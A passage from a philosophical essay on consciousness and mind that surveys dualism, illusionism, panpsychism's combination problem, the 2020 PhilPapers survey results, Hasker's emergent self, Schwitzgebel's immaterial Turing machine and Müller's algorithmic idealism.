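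The first is that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information that a brain makes available for speech and action. For example, colours differ in hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system analyses light along three dimensions. The second is that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, whatever their material. Chalmers argues for this by supposing that it is false:

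1. Suppose a silicon copy of your brain, with one chip for each neuron, sees blue where you see red.
2. Replace your neurons with chips a few at a time. At some stage, replacing less than a tenth of the brain must change what you see.
3. Install those chips beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. The tomato in front of you alternates between red and blue.
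5. The chips do exactly what the neurons do, so you never say or think that anything has changed.

He finds it very hard to believe that you could miss such a change while paying attention. The argument is good, but it assumes that noticing depends only on organisation. Someone who agrees with Seth that experience depends on life could say that the chips remove real noticing along with the experience, leaving only the reports.

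The basic law Chalmers suggests is that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. He calls the idea extremely speculative and wonders whether even a thermostat might have some very simple experience.

In this proposal, experience is basic, but cognition still has to be built. Complex experience occurs only with complex information processing, so experiences like yours require a brain or something equally elaborate. The laws don't cover a mind with no physical organisation.

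### What would experience do?

Physicists have found no movement of a body that needs a non-physical cause. Many philosophers conclude that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical one. This leads to an argument against dualism:

1. Pain sometimes makes people pull their hands away from a stove.
2. Every such movement has a sufficient physical cause.
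3. These movements don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes, like a man whom two gunmen shoot at the same moment.
4. Therefore the pain is physical.

A dualist has to reject one of the premises. Interactionists reject the second, so they expect some nerve cells to fire when, according to the laws of physics, they shouldn't. Others reject the third and accept that everything we do because of our feelings has two sufficient causes. Epiphenomenalists reject the first. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which does nothing to drive the engine. On this view, a burn causes both the pain and the movement, but the pain causes nothing, not even your saying "ouch". Likewise, being conscious played no part in causing Chalmers to write about consciousness.

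Chalmers suggests a way to avoid this. Physics describes what matter does but arguably not what it is in itself. If matter's inner nature is experience, then experience causes the effects that physics describes. This view is close to panpsychism, which has its own problems.

Believers in souls also face what the philosopher Jaegwon Kim called the pairing problem. Suppose two rifles fire at once and two men die. We can tell which shot killed which man by tracing the bullets through space. Now suppose two souls decide at the same moment to raise an arm, and two arms go up. If souls are not in space, no path or distance determines which soul raised which arm. Kim concluded that a thing outside space couldn't cause anything.

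The dualist can reply that a basic law ties each soul to one body. Such a law is logically possible, but it would have to be about particular individuals, and no known law of physics is. The problem is to explain why your soul, if you have one, can raise your arm but not the arm of the person beside you. It doesn't affect property dualists, who think experiences belong to brains, and it may be milder for God, who is supposed to be able to move anything.

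### Why feelings fit behaviour

If laws connect brain states with feelings, they might have connected them differently. Suppose a burn puts your brain into state X, which makes you pull your hand away and avoid the stove in future. In our world, X comes with pain. If X came with pleasure, and the brain state that makes you go back for more cake came with pain, you would avoid pleasure and seek out pain, while your body behaved just as it does now.

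In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett argue that the fit between feelings and behaviour is evidence for God. Natural selection can explain why we have states that make us withdraw from damage. But if physical events have only physical causes, selection can't explain why those states hurt, because animals with the same brains would survive equally well whatever they felt. Supposing that feelings affect behaviour doesn't solve the problem by itself, since damage might then have caused pleasure, and pleasure might have caused withdrawal.

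Our reports about experience also fit the experience itself. For example, we say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does. Cutter and Crummett compare this to a machine that prints words and makes sounds. If it gives a soft buzz whenever it is about to print LOUD, a shared cause inside the machine could explain the pattern. But if it makes a loud noise before LOUD, a high note before HIGH and a rising tone before RISING, we would also want to know why the sounds match the words.

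A good God would have a reason to match feelings with behaviour, because creatures can then act sensibly on what they feel. Suppose theism starts out one tenth as probable as atheism, and harmony is 50 times as likely if theism is true. Then

1/10 × 50 = 5

and theism ends up five times as probable as atheism. The authors call 50 a very conservative figure. If you start from Adelstein's 1 per cent, the same factor takes you to about 34 per cent. But a factor of 50 is worth less than six bits, so it makes almost no difference to someone who judges God's starting probability by the size of a file.

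Physicalists answer that if pain is state X, neither can occur without the other. Cutter and Crummett reply that functionalism in general implies only that pain is some functional state or other. For all we knew before we looked, that state could have been the one that makes us approach things, so they think we are as lucky with the identity as a dualist is with the laws.

This works against physicalists who think that we discover what pain is by observation, as chemists discovered what water is. It doesn't work against those who think that "pain" partly means a state we try to get rid of. On their view it takes no luck for pain to go with avoidance, just as it takes no luck for bachelors to be unmarried. Cutter and Crummett assume that this view is false, but it needs only a modest probability to weaken their argument. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is true if there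 is no God. Given that there are feelings at all, it guarantees harmony, so

P(harmony | atheism) ≥ 0.2
P(harmony | theism) / P(harmony | atheism) ≤ 1 / 0.2 = 5

To keep the factor of 50, you would have to give the view a probability of no more than 2 per cent.

A dualist who doesn't believe in God can also point out that one short law might produce many of the matches at once. If the structure of experience always follows the structure of information in the brain, then red will look similar to orange wherever the brain encodes them similarly. Such a law doesn't seem to explain why burns hurt, though, because two feelings could have the same structure and intensity while one was agony and the other delight.

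The argument's proponents acknowledge that harmony may support other views equally well, such as one on which the universe tends towards what is valuable without any God. The argument also has to take suffering into account. Laws that make burns unpleasant allow people to protect themselves, but the actual laws also produce terrible pain in patients who can do nothing about it. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid also asks why the laws linking matter and experience apply to anything that exists, since they might have attached experience only to arrangements of matter that never occur.

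### Is experience an illusion?

Illusionists give the most direct answer, which is that experience, in the sense that creates the hard problem, doesn't exist. They say that brains misrepresent themselves as having it. Dennett defended a view of this kind for decades.

Their best argument starts from what Chalmers calls the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think and say there is a hard problem. The meta-problem is one of the easy problems, because it concerns judgements and speech.

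1. If physics is closed, there is a physical explanation of why we are convinced that experience is something beyond the physical.
2. That explanation doesn't mention anything beyond the physical.
3. So we would be just as convinced if there were nothing of the kind.
4. Therefore our conviction is little evidence that there is.

A zombie would be as sure as a conscious person that it was conscious, and might write about its consciousness too. Nobody has yet explained this certainty in detail, but part of the explanation may be that brains keep only a rough record of what they are doing, as with the blind people who felt echoes as pressure on the face. Perhaps red seems simple and hard to describe because a brain that tracks colours doesn't need a record of how it does so.

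The usual objection is that there can't be an illusion of pain, because if you seem to be in pain, you are. Chalmers says that a theory that denies experience "solves" the problem "by ducking the question". Vitalists introduced the vital spirit to explain other things, so biologists could drop it when they found a better explanation, but experience is itself the thing we want to explain.

An illusionist can reply that "seem" has two meanings. When a stick in water seems bent to someone who knows it is straight, part of what this means is that the person's brain represents it as bent. Illusionists say that pain seems to have a private inner quality only in the sense that the brain represents it as having one. This reply is consistent, but it is very hard to believe during a toothache. It also raises the question of why pain matters. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, defends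 his earlier argument that consciousness in the disputed sense probably has no special moral importance. If so, torture would have to be wrong for some other reason, such as that its victims desperately want it to stop.

### How philosophers divide

Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the PhilPapers Survey in October and November 2020, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The figures below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, include everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer.

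| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% | 1,733 |
| God | Atheism 66.9%, theism 18.9% | 1,770 |
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16.4%, conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4% | 1,610 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5% | 1,020 |
| Is there a hard problem? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8% | 998 |

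(Identity theorists hold that each type of experience is a type of brain state, and eliminativists that consciousness doesn't exist. The remaining respondents gave other answers, such as that the question was unclear, and a few chose more than one.)

A narrow majority of the philosophers surveyed accept physicalism. Even more accept that there is a hard problem of consciousness, so at least one in seven accepts both, unless very different groups answered the two questions. The most popular answer about zombies is that they are conceivable but impossible, which is the main physicalist reply to Chalmers. *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) notes that panpsychism wasn't an option in the previous survey, in 2009. About a quarter of the non-physicalists now choose it, and the rest are dualists.

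Rejecting physicalism doesn't usually seem to lead people to believe in God. The percentages correspond to 556 non-physicalists and 335 theists, so at least 221 of the non-physicalists were not theists.

These numbers are good evidence that the question is open among people who have studied it, and that neither dualism about consciousness nor physicalism is an eccentric view. They are weak evidence about which is true. The survey covered philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and about 80 per cent of those who took part described their tradition as analytic. Philosophers also read the same books and learn from one another, so a thousand of them don't provide a thousand independent opinions. People with strong views may be more likely to answer, too. The question about consciousness was optional for most participants. When the organisers used only the answers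 from people who had to respond, and adjusted for gender and specialism, support for dualism fell from 19.4 to 15.1 per cent. (Both figures count those who skipped the question, so they are lower than the one in the table.)

Asking only the experts doesn't solve the problem. In the 2009 survey, about 72 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with about 15 per cent of philosophers overall. Perhaps the specialists had studied the arguments more carefully, but believers are also more likely to choose the subject.

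The 2020 survey had no question about whether thinking, as opposed to feeling, needs something non-physical. The nearest question was what makes a mental state be about something. Of the 717 people who answered it, 34.7 per cent chose causes or biological functions (the most popular answer), 13.7 per cent said that aboutness is primitive, and 12.6 per cent chose experience.

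## If mind is basic, do larger minds still have to be built?

Panpsychists take experience to be as basic as electric charge. If they are right, nobody has to explain how experience first appeared, because it was there all along. But an electron's experience would presumably be very faint and simple. A person reading on a train with a sore foot has a stronger and more complex experience, and panpsychists still have to explain how the simple kind leads to it.

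### A hundred feelings

Galen Strawson argued in 2006 that anyone who takes both physics and experience seriously should be a panpsychist. Water is liquid although no single molecule is, because being liquid is only a matter of how molecules slide past one another. Strawson thought nothing similar could turn wholly unfeeling particles into a creature that feels, so he concluded that the particles must already have some experience. Goff (2006), who later became a leading panpsychist, replied that it is "perfectly unintelligible" how thousands of small experiences could come together as one big one.

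William James described this difficulty, now called the combination problem, in 1890. He imagined telling twelve men one word each of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, and however hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James thought the same was true of feelings. If you packed a hundred feelings together and a feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could have deduced from the others.

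You can't coherently imagine all the bricks of a wall in place and no wall, but you can apparently imagine every particle in a brain having its own faint experience while the person feels nothing. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers calls such people panpsychist zombies. They are awkward for panpsychists, many of whom reject physicalism because they can imagine ordinary zombies. If that argument works against physicalism, a very similar one seems to show that our experience doesn't consist of the experiences of particles.

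Chalmers adds that the qualities and the structure of our experience need explaining too. Physics has only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge. If each has one kind of experience as its inner nature, all the qualities of our experience must come from those few kinds. A few kinds can produce many others, as a television makes over 16 million colours from red, green and blue, but mixing colours never produces a smell. The structure of experience is also hard to explain, because what you see is arranged roughly like the scene in front of you, while your brain is a tangled network of cells. It would help if experience had the same structure as the information in the brain, as Chalmers has suggested, but he can't see why the experiences of particles would combine to match that structure.

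### Ways to make one subject out of many

Goff has proposed that a relation called phenomenal bonding joins small subjects into a larger one. Gregory Miller thinks we already know this relation from our own experience. When you hear a kettle while looking out of a window, the sound and the view are parts of one experience. Perhaps the same relation can join the experiences of particles.

Chalmers considers phenomenal bonding one of the more promising answers, but it is hard to say where the bonding would stop. Suppose it accompanies every causal link between particles. If A bonds with B and B with C, and all three therefore share one experience, then the bonding continues through your skull and into the air, and the whole universe is a single subject. If bonds don't carry over like this, there are countless tiny subjects and still nobody who has your experience. In *Are Composite Subjects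 Possible?* (2024), Siddharth S makes the more basic objection that phenomenal bonding at best explains how subjects would combine if they could, and that nobody has shown that they can.

Other panpsychists give up on combining small subjects:

| Answer | How we get a human subject | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A law of nature produces a new subject when matter has the right arrangement | The new subject is a further basic thing, with the same problems about causing movements as a soul |
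| Quantum holism | Entangled particles, which physics treats as one system, have one experience | Brains don't seem to contain large, stable entangled systems |
| Cosmopsychism | The universe is the basic subject, and we are somehow derived from it | One subject now has to yield many, each unaware of what the others feel |

*Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* defends cosmopsychism, the view that individual minds derive from one cosmic mind, as a way around the combination problem. Chalmers thinks dividing one mind into many looks just as hard as combining many into one.

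According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, panpsychists generally agree that they can't yet fully explain how small minds combine into larger ones. It compares their position to that of Darwin, who died long before modern genetics filled in the details of his theory. Chalmers is more pessimistic, and compares the task to juggling seven balls with both hands tied behind one's back. Mendelovici (2019) points out in *Panpsychism’s Combination Problem Is a Problem for Everyone* that we all need to explain how sights and sounds form one experience, whether or not we think electrons have experiences. She suggests that we don't know some key facts about how mental things combine. That seems a fair defence against the charge that panpsychism is impossible, but a panpsychist who uses it can't also claim to have explained human experience.

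Even a complete explanation of how small minds combine into larger ones would leave cognition unexplained. If every particle in a pocket calculator had some feeling, the calculator would add no better than before, and without its wiring it still couldn't add at all. So a panpsychist needs the same account of inference and memory as a physicalist.

### Can a subject have parts?

Some philosophers conclude from James's sort of example that no conscious subject has parts. Immanuel Kant reported a famous version of the argument in 1781 and called it the Achilles, meaning the strongest, of the arguments about the soul:

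1. Suppose that a thing with parts thinks of a line of verse.
2. Each part then contains only part of the thought, such as a single word.
3. Words spread among separate beings never make up the thought of a whole line.
4. Therefore whatever thinks of the line has no parts.

Kant didn't accept this argument. He said that a body's motion is the combined motion of all its parts, and that nothing in the mere idea of a thought rules out its being the combined work of many things too. The third step looks weaker if the beings can affect one another, as the columns of an adding circuit do when they pass on a carry, whereas James's twelve men each think alone. This reply explains how many things could put a thought together, but it doesn't show that the whole would be aware of anything.

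Barnett, in *You are Simple*, bases a modern version on pairs of people. If you pinch your arm and I pinch mine, there are two pains, but the pair of us feels nothing. Barnett thinks everyone will accept this, and asks why it is true. One explanation is that two people are too few, but the population of the world doesn't seem to have an experience of its own either. Another is that you and I aren't connected in the right way. To test this, Barnett imagines that scientists shrink us, train us to exchange signals exactly as the two halves of Paul McCartney's brain do, and put us in his skull in their place. When someone pinches his right arm, we pass the signals along, his head turns, and his mouth says, "Stop that!" Barnett still finds it absurd that the pair of us, or the system we form, could feel the pinch. He also rejects the explanations that pairs have the wrong kind of parts or are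 mere collections rather than structures, along with every combination of these explanations. He is left with the explanation that pairs of people can't be conscious because they have parts, which conscious beings lack.

The philosopher Andrew Bailey offers two other explanations. The first is that pairs of people don't exist. You and I exist, but we don't make up a third object that could have or lack a feeling. The second is that consciousness is maximal, meaning that no conscious thing is part of another conscious thing. Being a rock seems to be maximal too. Theodore Sider, quoted in Trenton Merricks's *Maximality and Consciousness*, observes that a large hunk of matter may contain exact duplicates of rocks as parts, but that these aren't rocks while they are embedded in it. If consciousness follows a similar rule, our pair isn't conscious because you and I are. Neurons presumably aren't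 conscious, so they don't prevent a brain from being conscious.

If maximality is true, whether you are conscious depends partly on what surrounds you, since you would feel nothing if you were part of a larger conscious thing. A panpsychist who thinks that conscious particles make up conscious people can't accept maximality. It also doesn't explain why a pair of carrots feels nothing, which Barnett thinks we also know just by reflecting. But carrots don't process information or control a body, so a physicalist hardly needs a special principle to explain why they feel nothing.

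Barnett admits that his argument has "escape routes" and doesn't expect to persuade confident materialists. He suggests that we find it easy to think of a human body as conscious because it looks like one solid thing, which lets us forget its parts. A physicalist can use similar reasoning against him and say that pairs seem incapable of feeling because the word "pair" makes us think of two separate things and forget how they might be connected. Rory Madden, whose related explanation Mills (2020) discusses in *Consciousness and Topology*, thinks we expect a conscious being to be in one piece, and a pair of people isn't. Rickabaugh (2025), in *Why There is No Us in Consciousness*, maintains that none of the objections so far defeats Barnett. In the McCartney case, though, each of us would have to do the work of about 43 billion neurons, so our intuitions are weak evidence, as they are about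 Searle's Chinese room.

### A self that a brain produces

The American philosopher William Hasker accepts that a conscious self isn't made of parts, but he thinks the brain produces it. In *The Emergent Self* (1999) he compares the self to a magnetic field. A magnet generates a field that is distinct from the magnet and has effects of its own. Similarly, Hasker thinks, a brain that is complex enough generates a nonphysical self that can act on the brain in return. He calls this view emergent dualism.

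His view fits the evidence about brain damage better than Descartes's does. If the brain keeps the self going from moment to moment, we would expect anaesthetics to stop the self from thinking and injuries to impair it. The view also explains why your self controls your body and not your neighbour's, since your brain produces that self. Split brains are harder to explain, because if the two halves come to have separate experiences after surgery, one self without parts has become two.

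On this view a mind is both non-physical and built. The self has no parts that anyone could take out and examine, but it exists only because cells have grown and connected in a certain way, and evolution had to produce such cells first. The comparison with magnets also shows that something can lack separable parts and still be complicated, since a full description of a field must give its strength and direction at every point. A self that remembers a childhood and speaks Finnish would presumably need a long description too, covering whatever features correspond to the memories and the grammar.

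Hasker, a Christian, thinks God could keep a self in existence after its brain dies. He can also believe that God's mind never needed a brain. But he can't use human minds as examples of minds that came before matter, because he thinks matter produced them all.

### An angel that adds

In *How to Build an Immaterial Computer*, Schwitzgebel (2017) asks whether a soul outside space could be a computer, and sets out to design an immaterial one. He notes that Hilary Putnam, who did much to develop functionalism, had already said that the theory of computation doesn't require computers to be material.

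His model is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. At each step it looks up its current state and the symbol in front of it in a table of rules, which specifies what to write, which state to enter and whether to move left or right. With enough time and tape, such a machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

Schwitzgebel describes a soul called Angel, whose moods serve as the states of a Turing machine and whose imagined musical notes serve as its symbols. Instead of a tape, Angel has a perfect memory that links each whole number to a note, with middle C as the blank. Where a Turing machine would move along its tape, Angel adds one to a running count or subtracts one from it.

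Five rules are enough for a program that does addition, though Schwitzgebel doesn't write one. To represent 2 + 3, Angel remembers the notes G G E G G G, starting from the number 0, and C for every number after that. Each G counts as one, and the E stands for the plus sign.

| Mood | Note recalled | Note to remember instead | Next mood | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable | G | G | Miserable | +1 |
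| Miserable | E | G | Calm | +1 |
| Calm | G | G | Calm | +1 |
| Calm | C | C | Cheerful | −1 |
| Cheerful | G | C | Blissful (stop) | −1 |

Angel starts out miserable at 0. He passes two Gs, changes the E to a G, passes three more Gs and reaches a C. Then he goes back one place and changes the last G to a C. This takes eight steps and leaves five Gs, which is the answer.

Nothing here is physical, but Angel still needs four moods, three notes, a memory that keeps its entries apart and a rule for each situation he meets. A brass version of the same machine would need the same table, so making the soul immaterial does not shorten its description. A commenter on the post suggested that a Cartesian soul's operations are basic, so the answer to how it recalls or adds is "It just does." Schwitzgebel, replying to a different comment, agreed that there is "durable structure" in Angel.

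As with a soul's beliefs about Proust, calling the operations basic doesn't remove the need for structure. An Angel who remembers one eight-digit telephone number must differ in some way from an Angel who remembers another. There are 100 million such numbers, so he needs at least 100 million possible states, or about 27 bits of memory:

log₂(100,000,000) ≈ 26.6

He doesn't need 27 parts, because something without parts can still have many possible states. A point, for example, has no parts but can be in any of a vast number of places. So even if Barnett is right that subjects are partless, they may need a great many distinct states to think.

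### Knowing without calculating

Theists may answer, following Aquinas, that God doesn't work things out as Angel does. William Alston went further in 1986 and argued that God has no beliefs. A belief represents the world and can be wrong. On Alston's account, God is directly aware of the facts and so needs no such representation.

This reply to the argument from file sizes is better than it may first appear. A library contains a lot of information, but someone who can see every page at once doesn't need a second library in his head. If God's knowledge is like that, the detail belongs to the facts, and the theory adds only a single relation, awareness, between God and all of them. This view might even suit the doctrine that God has no parts. The doctrine's defenders can say that if there had been no penguins, God would have been the same in himself, and only what there was for him to be aware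 of would have been different.

But God is also supposed to have decided whether there would be penguins, and before he decided, there were no facts about actual penguins for him to see. The theist can say that God saw all the possibilities and how good each would be. The possibilities then have to be there for him to see, and his decision has to depend on them, since otherwise his knowledge would play no part in creation. If the short rule "choose what is best" always picked out one possibility, God might still need little internal detail. If several possibilities were equally good, something else would have to settle the choice.

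The reply seems consistent, and it avoids building a mind from smaller steps. But the minds we know don't support it, since even seeing a page takes eyes and a large part of a brain. The theist has to posit an awareness of every fact, without any process that produces it, and count this awareness as one simple thing.

### Starting with a string of bits

The physicist Markus Müller has a theory that starts from the observer instead of the physical world. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) sets out its two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about an observer at a given moment depends on its "self state", an abstract pattern that might be a string of bits. The second is that an observer moves from one self state to the next at random, with the probabilities that an ideal method of learning from experience would assign. Müller starts with this learning rule and tries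 to derive the appearance of a lawful world from it, whereas we normally suppose that we can learn from experience because the world has laws.

In his simplest version, called the bit model, the self state x grows by one bit at a time. The chance that the next bit is b is

M(b | x)

where M is Solomonoff's rule, which favours continuations that short programs would produce. Suppose your state so far is a long row of ones. The chance that a zero comes next shrinks as the row gets longer, and for a row of n ones it is usually of the order of 1/n. Patterns therefore tend to continue, although there is no outside world to keep them going.

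Müller proves a more general result. Let μ be any process that a computer could simulate, with random events allowed, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. Then, with a probability of at least

2^(−K(μ))

the chances for your next bit will come closer and closer to those that μ gives. From then on, things will go for you almost exactly as if you were living in a world that ran on μ. This guaranteed minimum is far higher for worlds with short programs, so Müller says you should expect to find yourself in what looks like an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. He also argues that in ordinary circumstances, what happens to your friend from his own point of view will match what you see happen to him.

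The theory doesn't specify which simple laws to expect, and Müller says it has nothing to offer on particle physics or quantum gravity. The bit model is also unrealistic in that a self state never loses a bit, so nobody could ever really forget anything. Müller is still looking for a version that allows forgetting and keeps the theorems.

Despite its name, algorithmic idealism doesn't begin with a mind in Berkeley's sense or Adelstein's. Müller says the theory isn't really a form of idealism and isn't directly about consciousness. Most self states are just patterns. Only a few describe anything we would call an observer, and fewer still a conscious one. One of his examples is the planet Earth, encoded as an enormous string that records what each tiny cube of it is made of. The empty string, which encodes no knowledge or desires, is also a self state. In the bit model, a self state detailed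 enough to describe someone who can think is a very long string, which can be reached only by adding one bit at a time.
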